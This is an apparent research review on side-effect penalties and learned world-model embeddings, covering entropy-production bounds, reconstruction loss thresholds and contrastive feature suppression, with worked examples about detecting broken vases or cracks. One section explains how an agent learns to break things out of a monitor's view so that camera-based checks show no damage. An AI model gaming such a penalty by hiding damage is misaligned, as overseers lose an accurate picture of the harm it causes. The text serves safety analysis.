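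The size of the underestimate depends on what the observer misses. In one of Gomez-Marin and colleagues' examples, a moving trap drags a particle through a fluid. Measuring the particle's position only at the start, the middle and the end can still recover all but a few percent of the dissipation. *Estimating dissipation from single stationary trajectories* (Roldán and Parrondo, 2010) describes a much worse case, which is the closest physical counterpart to the cupboard. A particle hops between three positions while an uneven energy landscape switches on and off. If the switching is very fast and the record contains only positions, the apparent entropy production is zero, although the system keeps dissipating energy.

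Longer sequences of positions can reveal some of the irreversibility that merging states hides. When Roldán and Parrondo applied a force that stopped the particle's average drift, pairs of positions gave no evidence of time's direction, but blocks of three did. In *Learning entropy production via neural networks* (2020), Kim, Bae and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences of up to 128 positions from the same kind of system. Its estimates approached the value that an infinitely long record of positions would give. That value is still only a lower bound on the true entropy production, because the record omits the on/off state.

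The choice of embedding also affects how much irreversibility remains visible. Ji and colleagues simulated 16 beads joined by springs, with heat baths at different temperatures. When they trained a two-number embedding to tell forward from reversed steps, it captured 25% of the entropy production. The two leading components from principal component analysis, a standard method that favours accurate reconstruction of the data, were worse at showing the irreversible motion. An embedding can therefore describe most of a system's state and still lose much of the evidence about whether its steps are running forward or in reverse.

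### The bound has a condition, and covers only the average

Seifert (2025), in *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories*, stresses that encoding a reversed recording must give the same result as encoding the original and then reversing it. An encoder that processes one frame at a time meets this condition, but one that carries memory from frame to frame generally does not. Seifert's example is a record of the last milestone a particle passed, which depends on the direction the particle came from. If the condition fails, the embedded data can look more irreversible than the system is, and can show a direction in time even at equilibrium, where there is none. The proof of the return inequality makes a similar assumption, that a state gives the same embedding on every visit.

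Even where the condition holds, the bound applies to the whole collection of pairs, so merging can still make an individual step look less reversible. Suppose a robot sometimes knocks one of two identical-looking sealed boxes off a table. One box holds a rubber ball and the other a wine glass. The ball survives and the robot puts its box back, so that fall scores 0.5. The glass breaks, so its fall scores 0. If the encoder merges the two and they contribute equally many pairs, both falls score 0.25. The ball's fall now looks harder to undo than it is, while the glass's fall looks easier, and a veto threshold of 0.2 no longer blocks it.

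This example also shows why merging is still dangerous for losses in particular. The merged score always lies between the highest and lowest of the scores that go into it. A step the agent never undoes starts at 0, the lowest possible score, so merging can raise its score but cannot lower it. When merging overestimates risk, it does so for steps that were reversible to begin with.

Rare events also have little effect on the average. Suppose a breakage makes up one step in 10,000 and is a thousand times more common than its reverse. It contributes only about 0.0007 to $D$. If the rest of the robot's day contained enough pouring, cutting and cooking, an encoder could hide that breakage completely and still preserve nearly all of $D$. A high $D$ on embeddings is therefore no evidence that any particular loss is detectable.

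### Clocks, friction and skilled repairers

Estimators can also make the opposite error and treat harmless steps as irreversible. The simplest cause is a clock in the observation, such as the time stamp on a security camera's image. No frame recurs, so an estimator that counts exact returns gives every action a score of 0. A precedence classifier can determine the order of frames from the time stamp alone, and its veto would then reject every action, including standing still.

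Rahaman and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding a steadily increasing signal to the state in their vase world. Their h-potential, the learned number that should rise only with irreversible change, then rose at every step. Most of the jumps from broken vases remained visible above this new baseline. A system that looks for unusually large jumps could therefore still work, but one that penalizes any rise would penalize the agent at every step, even when it broke nothing. An encoder that drops the added signal fixes this by merging states that differ only in time, so here merging improves the estimate.

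Friction causes a subtler false alarm. A pendulum left alone in air swings less and less, so records of it contain wide swings before narrow ones. An estimator trained on those records will treat the slowing as irreversible, though a robot could undo it with one push. Rahaman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mountain Car, a standard task. With friction added, the potential was highest where the car sat still at the bottom of a valley, even though the task is to drive out. Without friction, the potential was about ten times smaller and carried no useful information.

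Their explanation for the pendulum, that its state leaves out the microscopic motion behind friction, is compatible with the data processing inequality, even though leaving something out appears to create irreversibility. The explanation concerns the laws of motion, while the inequality concerns recordings of what happens. The laws that govern the air molecules work equally well forward and backward in time, but a complete recording of the molecules looks different when reversed. For a pendulum to speed up by itself, countless molecules would have to start out moving in exactly the right way, which essentially never happens. The full recording is therefore at least as one-sided as a recording of the pendulum's position alone. Leaving out the molecules hides both the reason for the direction and the fact that the laws allow the reverse.

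The last cause is the behavior recorded in the training data, rather than merging. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a kintsugi master, who repairs broken pots, so the records contain broken pots before whole ones. A precedence veto trained on these records would give the step from whole to broken a score of 1, which looks safe, and the step from broken to whole a score of 0. It would therefore allow the robot to smash pots and forbid it to mend them. Averaging over all possible policies would in principle remove this dependence on one person's skill, but Rahaman and colleagues consider it infeasible for most applications.

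### How a penalty can favour hidden damage

When an agent learns from a reward that includes these estimates, errors in them also affect what it does. Suppose a robot can put the plates away by three routes. The slow one damages nothing. The two faster ones each break a vase, one in plain view and one behind the cupboard door. The designer subtracts 5 points for any breakage the estimator detects.

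| Route | Reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Visible breakage | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden breakage | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent learns to take the route with the highest total, which is the one where it breaks a vase out of view. Without the penalty, it would have no preference between the two fast routes. If it split 100 errands evenly between them, it would break 50 vases in view and 50 out of view. With the penalty, it breaks all 100 out of view. Anyone who judged the penalty by the damage on camera would conclude that it had eliminated breakage.

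This happens even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Trial and error reinforces whatever earns more reward, and the hidden route earns more because the penalty does not apply to it. Similarly, the agent does better by giving up anything the reward omits if protecting it would lower the agent's reward even slightly.

A larger penalty makes no difference to the hidden route. Rahaman and colleagues propose the adjusted reward

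$$\hat r_t = r_t - \beta\,\max\{h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\,0\}$$

which subtracts any rise in the potential, multiplied by $\beta$. If $h$ takes the embedding as its input and the embedding is the same before and after the breakage, the difference is exactly zero, and so is the penalty for every value of $\beta$. A veto does no better. It removes the visible breakage from the list and leaves the agent to choose between 8 and 10.

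How often an agent would find such a route depends on whether one exists, whether the agent tries it during training, and how many points it loses by taking it. In this example, the safe route would score higher if shutting the door on the shards took long enough to lose the agent more than 2 points.

Partial detection can also be enough. If the estimator detects a hidden breakage with probability $q$ and the penalty is $B$, the route's average return is $10 - qB$, and the agent prefers the safe route when $qB$ is greater than 2. With a penalty of 5, the estimator has to detect more than 40% of hidden breakages. At 10% detection, the penalty has to be above 20, and any false alarms would impose that larger penalty on harmless actions. If the embeddings are identical throughout, $q$ is 0 and no penalty is large enough.

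## What reconstruction training keeps and what it drops

Whether an encoder merges the states before and after a loss depends largely on its training objective. A common objective is *reconstruction training*, in which a second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the camera image from the embedding. This gives some protection against encoder aliasing, since the decoder can draw a broken vase only if the embedding distinguishes it from a whole one. But no decoder rebuilds the image perfectly, and the objective penalizes some errors much less than others.

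### Pixel error and a charge for information

The best-known world models of this kind are the Dreamer family, whose agents learn by practising on sequences that the model predicts. Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, give the objective of one version, DreamerV2. With $o_t$ for the image at time $t$, $r_t$ for the reward, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the embedding, training minimises the sum over time of

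$$-\ln p(o_t\mid z_t)\;-\;\ln p(r_t\mid z_t)\;+\;\beta\, D\big(q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)$$

The first term is the image error. If the decoder models its errors as random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel value, this term is the squared error summed over the whole image, divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. A smaller $\sigma^2$ gives pixel errors more weight. The second term is the error in predicting the reward.

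The third term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the embedding the encoder produces after receiving the image and the one the predictor produces beforehand. In effect, it penalizes the information that the new image adds, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In DreamerV3, a later version, the penalty has no effect below about 1.4 bits per time step, as Kim, Lanier and colleagues explain in *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024).

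The image term weights all pixels equally, so a pixel on the kitchen wall counts as much as one on the vase. The reward term can favour a small object, but only if the reward depends on it. (A model that learns only to predict reward drops whatever the reward does not depend on.) Keeping a feature therefore lowers the total loss only when it reduces the error by more than the penalty for keeping it. The *salience* of a feature is how much it contributes to the training loss, which depends on its size, contrast, frequency and use in prediction.

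### The noise level as a threshold

For linear networks, this trade-off has an exact solution. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies the variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder trained without actions or rewards to minimise image error plus a penalty on the amount of information encoded. The paper proves that the best linear VAE matches probabilistic principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of independent patterns, or components, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

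Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of component $j$ in the training images. The noise accounts for $\sigma^2$ of it whatever the encoder does, and the embedding can account for a further amount $l_j^2$. The best fit makes the total match the data:

$$\lambda_j = \sigma^2 + l_j^2$$

If $\lambda_j$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, the embedding supplies the difference. If $\lambda_j$ is smaller, $l_j^2$ would have to be negative, so the best value is zero. The embedding then contains no information about that component, and the decoder draws its average in every image.

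Rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the same cut-off. For independent features with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the most economical code gives feature $j$

$$b_j = \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_j}{\sigma^2}\Big)\ \text{bits}$$

This rule is called *reverse water-filling*, with $\sigma^2$ as the water level. A feature whose variance is below that level gets no bits. Above it, each fourfold increase in variance adds one bit. Raising $\beta$ has the same effect as raising the water level.

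Lucas and colleagues then trained ordinary nonlinear VAEs on images of handwritten digits and faces, with the noise level fixed at different values. They counted the dimensions of the embedding that carried almost no information about the image.

| Fixed noise level | Unused dimensions, digits (of 200) | Unused dimensions, faces (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 1 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 33% |
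| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

Except for the faces at 0.1, the pattern matches the linear theory's prediction. A feature can survive when a dimension goes unused, because another dimension may encode it.

Training can also adjust the noise level automatically, which in the linear case removes the risk of getting stuck with unused dimensions. This worked less well in the nonlinear networks. With faces, 53% of dimensions stayed unused when the noise level started at 10, and none did when it started at 0.001, although the noise level ended near 0.1 both times. So the number of unused dimensions depends partly on the starting noise level, a setting that few people would connect with safety.

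### A crack and a change of lighting

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Seo and colleagues used, contains 12,288 values. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a crack in a bowl changes 18 of them (six pixels) by 0.2 in 1% of the training frames. A lamp that is on in half the frames changes every value by 0.05. A feature that changes $n$ values by an amount $c$ in a share $p$ of frames has variance

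$$\lambda = n\,c^2\,p(1-p)$$

With a noise level of 0.01, the formulas give:

| Feature | Values changed | Size of change | Share of frames | Variance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 18 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.007 | 0 |
| Same crack, more common | 18 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| Lighting | 12,288 | 0.05 | 50% | 7.7 | 4.8 |

The lamp changes each value only a quarter as much as the crack does, but it causes about 1,000 times as much variance. The encoder keeps the lighting and drops the crack, although the camera recorded both.

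Doubling the number of changed values doubles the variance, while doubling the contrast quadruples it. Doubling the frequency of a rare feature nearly doubles the variance, which peaks when the feature is present in half the frames. This crack is close to the threshold, and would exceed it if it covered 26 values, had a contrast of 0.24 or appeared in 1.5% of frames. At the same contrast, a crack that appeared in one frame in 10,000 would have to cover over 2,500 values, about a fifth of the image, to exceed it.

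Frequency is the easiest of the three to change, because it depends on how people collect the data. Cracks stay rare if people replace the bowl after every accident, but a crack soon appears in many frames if the robot keeps working with the cracked bowl in view. A careful agent makes the problem worse, since its own recordings contain few examples of damage.

### What the linear calculation leaves out

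These figures assume linear networks, independent features, Gaussian distributions and a fixed noise level. But the crack and the lamp are each either present or absent, which takes at most one bit to record, so the 2.1 and 4.8 bits indicate only their relative priority.

The approximation changes whether the rare crack is kept. A nonlinear encoder can use a very short code for "no crack" and a longer one for "crack", which takes only about 0.08 bits per frame on average. At a noise level of 0.01, leaving the crack out adds pixel error equivalent to about 0.5 bits per frame, so an ideal nonlinear encoder would keep it.

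At a noise level of 1, omitting the crack adds pixel error worth only 0.005 bits, so the ideal encoder drops it too. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE programs fix the noise at this level. The ideal encoder would still keep the lighting, because omitting it would add error worth about 5.5 bits. Rarity therefore matters less to an ideal encoder than the linear formula implies, while size and contrast matter just as much as it implies.

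Dreamer's information penalty also favours keeping a record of lasting damage, because it applies only to what the predictor failed to predict. After a crack first appears, the predictor can predict it in every later frame, so keeping it in the state adds almost nothing to the penalty and reduces pixel error whenever the crack is in view. Even at a noise level of 1, a crack that starts once in 10,000 steps adds about 15 bits to the penalty and reduces pixel error by about 0.5 bits per visible frame, so it is worth keeping if it stays in view for about 30 frames.

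The objective alone therefore doesn't force a Dreamer model to drop a visible, permanent crack, but training may stop long before it reaches the ideal encoder. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found that autoencoders learn high-variance components first and low-variance ones exponentially more slowly. Rarity also matters, because a crack that appears in 1% of frames can contribute to the error only in those frames.

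Balestriero and LeCun also found that the early components were less useful for recognising objects than the ones that matter least for reconstruction. They filtered the photographs in a standard dataset, TinyImageNet, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom ones, which explain about 20% (the two sets overlap).

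In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten categories. They also trained one of each pair to predict the category from its embedding. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy could vary from 50% to almost 90%. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an embedding contains any particular detail. These tests covered object categories, not damage. The conflict between reconstruction and recognition was also much smaller for images without backgrounds.

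### Small objects in Dreamer-type models

Seo and colleagues tested DreamerV2 and their own system, Masked World Models (MWM), on Reach Target, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to reach a red block that is in a new place each time. DreamerV2 succeeded in under 20% of attempts and MWM in over 80%. When they decoded each model's predictions into images, only MWM's showed the block in the right place. DreamerV2 failed even though it also learned to predict the reward, which the task gave frequently.

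MWM also uses reconstruction, so the result does not show that reconstruction has to lose small objects. It trains its autoencoder separately from its predictor and hides 75% of the image features, which the autoencoder must fill in from the rest. These features come from early layers that mix neighbouring pixels. Hiding square patches of the image, the usual method, made small objects harder to learn. MWM differs from DreamerV2 in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the block's size. MWM also did better across 50 tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, averaging 81.7% success compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2.

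The autoencoder in Masked World Models (MWM) captured every block in the scene, but the predictor trained on top of it left out the blue and orange ones, which were irrelevant to the task. If the arm knocked an orange block off the table, a check that read only the predictor's output could miss this side effect. MWM also did significantly worse without reward prediction, so its success with small objects depended partly on a reward signal that indicated which ones mattered.

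In *FOCUS*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) found similar losses when they decoded DreamerV2's embeddings of simulated scenes. The decoded images showed the robot and background well, but reduced a banana to a yellow spot and left a can almost invisible against the background. A yellow spot may be enough to locate the banana, but it doesn't show whether the robot has squashed it.

Their system gives each object its own embedding and reconstructs it separately, using outlines from the simulator. It earned about 10% more reward than DreamerV2 at stacking cubes and about 35% more at turning a tap, though with only three training runs per method. The method needs a list of objects and treats everything else as one large background object. A scratch on the table would therefore share an embedding with the rest of the background and could be lost, much as in DreamerV2.

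Treating objects separately has not solved the problem in newer models either. *Mask2Real-WM* (2026) presents a robot-hand model that predicts object outlines first and then fills in their appearance. When the hand covers an object, the model sometimes predicts an empty scene and sometimes makes the object reappear somewhere else. A check on these predictions could flag a loss that never happened, or miss a real one because the object seems to have come back.

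*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes a different error in a model that represents objects as sets of particles. An object's features should change only when the arm touches it, but they began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close. Policies trained with this model learned to reach a block but struggled to grasp and lift it.

The predictor can also lose an object that the encoder captured. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows one retrained version of a robot world model predicting 64 steps of a task in which an arm carries an object to a basket. The object disappears from the predicted images while the arm is carrying it and reappears only in the basket. The paper argues that pixel error should not be the only measure of such a model. An object in a robot's grip covers few pixels, so a prediction without it can still have a low error.

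### The complaint that reconstruction keeps too much

Much recent work makes the opposite criticism. Islam and Huber (2026) argue in *TaskSense* that the parts of an image that matter for a task are often small, and that reconstruction fills the embedding with background clutter. The usual test is to play video behind a simulated robot. In their results, DreamerV3 averaged 777 points on six movement tasks with plain backgrounds, but 397 when the background was a random video frame at every step.

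Some models do well without reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced it with a form of joint-embedding prediction, in which the model predicts its own future embeddings, and matched Dreamer's performance in the survival game Crafter. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025), adding reconstruction to a model that had worked without it worsened performance on both easy and hard tasks. However, the researchers weighted every part of the training loss equally, and they cite evidence that the weights need careful balancing.

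Both complaints can be true, because the loss depends on pixels, not importance. In the earlier example, the encoder keeps too much if the lighting is irrelevant and too little if the crack matters. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) reports both faults in DreamerV3, using a test called NoisyShape. A shape appears on random video backgrounds and jumps to a random position at every step, while the agent's actions control its form, size and colour. DreamerV3's embedding recorded the position almost perfectly, although position is useless for prediction. After 15 steps of prediction without new images, DreamerV3 had largely lost the form.

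A background can also displace a detail that the encoder would otherwise keep. Encoding the lighting and the more common crack takes about 6.9 bits. If the embedding can hold only that much, adding a video that fills half the image can displace both. If the video's values have a standard deviation of 0.2, their total variance is about 250, or 25 per component when spread evenly over ten components. Reverse water-filling then assigns all 6.9 bits to the video, and the water level rises from 0.01 to about 9.6. The lighting and the crack get no bits because their variances, 7.7 and 0.18, are below that level.

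### Choosing what to reconstruct

The newer models keep reconstruction but limit it to part of the image. TaskSense divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and learns how much of each square to let through. It learns this partly through *inverse dynamics*, which uses two successive images to infer the agent's action. TaskSense averaged more points than DreamerV3 with random backgrounds (490 versus 397) but fewer with plain backgrounds (708 versus 777). On one running task, it emphasized the simulated cheetah's legs and suppressed its torso and the static scenery.

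Ignoring static scenery is sensible for running, but in a kitchen a vase is static scenery until the robot hits it. Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method assumes the features that reveal the agent's actions are the ones that matter for the task, and that this may not hold in the long run. The assumption could fail if a vase breaks some time after the robot nudges its shelf, because the break would reveal little about the robot's latest action.

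StarWM, by Zhang and colleagues, also uses inverse dynamics, along with a contrastive objective that favours whatever stays similar from one frame to the next. They tested whether it kept objects the agent does not control directly. With random backgrounds, the embedding accounted for 80% of the variation in the position of an object that stayed still within each run. With continuous video, this fell to 13%, because the video was also similar from frame to frame and replaced the object in the embedding. In a task with a ball on a string, which the agent moves only indirectly, StarWM scored 98 points with random backgrounds and 114 with continuous video.

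Adding reward prediction raised the ball scores to 303 and 304, which solves the problem for a ball that the reward depends on but doesn't help with a vase that has no effect on the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters to the task. They also warn that their 8 by 8 grid can be too coarse for tiny objects. In a 64 by 64 image, each square of such a grid covers 64 pixels, while the crack covers six pixels.

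Segmentation Dreamer, a method by Kim, Lanier and colleagues, reconstructs only the regions that a person has marked as relevant, such as the robot arm and the objects it handles. It needs between one and ten marked examples to adapt an existing image-segmentation model to a task. With exact outlines from the simulator, it performed as well on distracting backgrounds as ordinary training did on plain ones. The encoder could keep information about a vase if someone marked it. Unmarked objects don't affect the image error, however large they are, so the method does less than ordinary Dreamer to train the encoder to keep them.

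None of these experiments measured side effects, but they show that better scores on distracting backgrounds are not evidence that a model will detect damage, because the same filter that removes a moving video from the background can also remove a vase.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) treats an unusually high reconstruction error in DreamerV3 as a sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. This check compares the decoded image with the camera image, so it can in principle find details that the encoder dropped.

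The crack would be hard to find from the total error alone. If every value has independent noise of variance 0.01, the total squared error is normally about 123 and varies by about 1.6 from frame to frame, while the crack adds only 0.72. But the error in the 18 affected values rises fivefold, so a map of local errors could reveal the crack. Real reconstruction errors tend to cluster around edges and textures, which would make the crack harder to distinguish from ordinary errors.

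### Less damage with a one-number code

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that an autoencoder can help prevent side effects even when its embedding is a single number, so small embeddings do not always hide them. They used SafeLife, a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its side effects are the changes it causes to green patterns, which do not affect its points. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced these worlds as a benchmark for avoiding side effects, which it described as a large and unsolved problem.

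Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue some other goal. With one such goal, the adjusted reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - k\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the most progress the agent could expect to make towards the other goal after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other goal was to make the autoencoder's one number as large as possible. The researchers trained this autoencoder on 100,000 frames of random play, with no information about which cells mattered.

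They compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty, on four tasks.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

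In a further test on the first task, side effects increased with the size of the autoencoder's embedding in most settings. Turner and colleagues found that goals based on larger embeddings were harder for the agent to learn, which probably made the estimates of $Q$ less accurate.

These results show that smaller embeddings do not always mean more damage, but they do not contradict the argument about merged states. AUP penalizes actions based on how they change what the agent could achieve later, so destroying a pattern can incur a penalty even if the embedding's single number is the same immediately before and after. Turner and colleagues suspect that this works because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to reach, so almost any goal gives some protection.

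The penalty probably also depended on much more than the one number. Only the auxiliary goal came from shrunken images of the game, while all other learning used the game's internal state. The network that estimated $Q$ could therefore distinguish situations that the autoencoder merged.

The autoencoder's contribution is also uncertain. The researchers replaced it with a random weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken image. In the task with random yellow cells, this version earned as much reward as AUP and caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO. It caused no fewer side effects than DQN, which had no penalty, in the first task, and no fewer than PPO in the red-cell task. The autoencoder's number was therefore the better goal overall, but some of the reduction in side effects came from the penalty itself.

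The green patterns were also easy to detect. They were plentiful and in plain view, and random play could disturb them, so the training data probably contained many examples of damage. Turner and colleagues had not yet tested AUP under partial observability. A six-pixel crack that appears in one frame in a hundred would be a much harder test.

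## What contrastive and joint-embedding training keeps and what it drops

Contrastive training and joint-embedding prediction use no decoder. Neither sums errors over pixels, so a crack's small size no longer directly reduces its weight in the loss. Training pushes the encoder to keep the crack only if it helps match observations or predict later embeddings, and other features in the image are often enough for that.

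### The most that matching can reward

Contrastive training is a multiple-choice task. The program takes one observation and $N$ candidates. One candidate is related to the observation (another crop of the same photograph, say, or a frame from a moment later) and the rest are not. Training moves the embeddings of the related pair together and pushes the others away. The usual loss is InfoNCE. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, write it in a form equivalent to

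$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}e^{z\cdot z_i^{-}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the observation, $z^+$ is the embedding of the related candidate, and the $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the unrelated ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight goes to wrong candidates that look nearly right. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct candidate.

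A model that guesses gives each of the $N$ candidates a probability of $1/N$, so its loss is $\log N$. A model that is always right and fully confident has a loss of 0, so training can reduce the loss by at most $\log N$, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. Once the encoder has found 8 bits' worth of matching features, adding another doesn't reduce the loss further.

A yes-or-no record of damage that is true in 1% of observations carries about 0.08 bits. On its own, it would occasionally be useful, narrowing 256 candidates to three or four when the observation shows damage. But suppose the images come from 10,000 kitchens and the embedding already contains the layout of the room. The layout is then enough to identify the match unless a wrong candidate comes from the same kitchen, which happens in about 2.5% of tasks. In those tasks, the damage record helps only if the two candidates differ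 in damage, which happens about 2% of the time. The record therefore contributes one bit in roughly one task out of 2,000, so it adds an average of about 0.0005 bits instead of 0.08.

Reconstruction training has no such limit. A decoder given only the layout still draws the wrong pixels where the crack should be, and this error adds to the loss. The representation may still omit the crack, however, if the crack falls below the variance threshold.

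The result depends heavily on the data. If every image came from the same kitchen, layout wouldn't help the model tell images apart, and damage would be only one of several features it could use instead, along with lighting, the time of day and the position of the plates.

### Large digits and small ones

When a model learns one usable feature and loses another as a result, researchers call it *feature suppression*. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* using images of two handwritten digits. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, on these images, then trained a linear classifier to identify the 20-pixel digit from the embeddings of images that contained no other digit.

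| Width of the larger digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

The network trained with labels could classify the small digit, so the digit was legible. SimCLR lost the small digit because the large one was enough to find the match. SimCLR still scored about 99% with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in view did little harm by itself.

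Chen and colleagues also attached a random number to each image, using the same number in both versions. A few random bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning anything useful about the image, and neither larger batches nor other contrastive losses prevented this. The ceiling may explain why, since every bit that the encoder can match easily uses up one bit of the available reward, and doubling the number of candidates restores only one. Consistent with this, the batch size needed grew exponentially with the number of random bits. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, was much less affected.

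Better optimisation does not necessarily stop an encoder from dropping features. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for any single feature, one encoder that keeps it and another that drops it can both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof covers an idealised case with unlimited candidates and uniformly distributed features. They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss tended to capture colour better but shape and texture worse.

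The choice of wrong candidates also affects which features an encoder keeps. When Robinson and colleagues made the wrong candidates harder to reject, the encoders represented shape and texture better and colour worse. A second proof explains this trade-off by showing that the best encoder drops any feature that all the candidates share with the observation, because that feature cannot help pick out the right one. In the cracked bowl example, if the wrong candidates come from the same kitchen, layout cannot identify the match, so the encoder may represent the crack instead. But if a batch contains only images from before any accident, intactness is a shared feature, and training on that batch does not reward representing damage.

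Implicit feature modification, a remedy for feature suppression, alters the embeddings during training to weaken the features the encoder currently uses to match images. It reduced suppression and improved results on ordinary and medical images. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proposes adding a predictive loss because an encoder can drop features, still come very close to the lowest contrastive loss, and then get stuck there.

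The severity of suppression varies between methods. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found severe suppression in SimCLR and a milder form in MoCo-v2, another contrastive method. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues connect suppression to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn easy features at the expense of harder ones. Damage is sometimes one of the harder features. For example, a hairline crack is harder to learn than the colour of a wall.

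### A chipped bowl is still a bowl

In image training, the related pair usually consists of two copies of one photograph, each cropped at random and shifted in colour. Chen and colleagues explain that without the colour shifts, the encoder can match the copies by their overall colours and learns much less about what the objects are. The shifts make colour unreliable for matching, so the encoder learns to produce similar embeddings for differently coloured copies.

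This helps with recognising objects but makes damage harder to detect, because scorching, rust and food spoilage are largely changes of colour. The dead grass in Grinsztajn and colleagues' lawn experiment also differed from live grass mainly in colour.

Random cropping has a similar effect on small marks. Suppose each crop has a 50% chance of including a chip on the rim of a bowl. Among the pairs in which at least one crop shows the chip, two thirds show it in only one. In those pairs, an encoder that records the chip gives the two crops different embeddings, which the loss penalizes. The bowl is large enough that most crops include part of it, so its shape remains a good basis for matching.

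A designer who knew which damage to expect could leave out the alterations that hide it, but this is hard to do for every feature at once. The 2023 version of *Addressing Feature Suppression* gives the example of a digit printed on a photograph of an object. Removing the background would help the encoder learn the digit, but it would also remove the object.

### Why lasting damage has an advantage in video

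Agents that learn from video can use time instead of altered copies. The encoder either treats the next frame as the related observation or learns by predicting the next embedding. This seems well suited to permanent damage because, as in the Dreamer models, once a crack has appeared, its presence now predicts its presence later.

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) show how strong the preference for unchanging features can be. They trained encoders on clips of a dot moving over a noisy background. Joint-embedding methods ignored noise that changed at every frame and recorded the dot's position, but they failed to record the dot when the noise stayed fixed within each clip.

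The encoder and predictor can satisfy every term in the loss without representing the moving dot. The encoder copies some values of the background noise into the embedding, and the predictor copies the embedding forward unchanged, so the prediction error is exactly zero. Because the noise differs from clip to clip, the embeddings do too, which satisfies the terms that prevent collapse.

Another of their tests had three dots in a square with sides of length 1: one the agent moved, one that moved at random and one that stayed still within each clip. The table gives the error in recovering each dot's position. VICReg is a joint-embedding method whose extra loss terms keep the embeddings varied.

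| Training method | Dot the agent moves | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

A cracked bowl left on the counter resembles the stationary dot, which both joint-embedding methods recorded well. The score in the video game Pong is an even closer parallel because, like a count of breakages, it only goes up. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) cites a result from *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) in which a joint-embedding model kept the score and suppressed the fast-moving ball.

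Persistence isn't enough by itself, though. Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained encoder of this type selects features as a set. If $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of the features in set $S$ at time $t$, the encoder keeps the set with the largest

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

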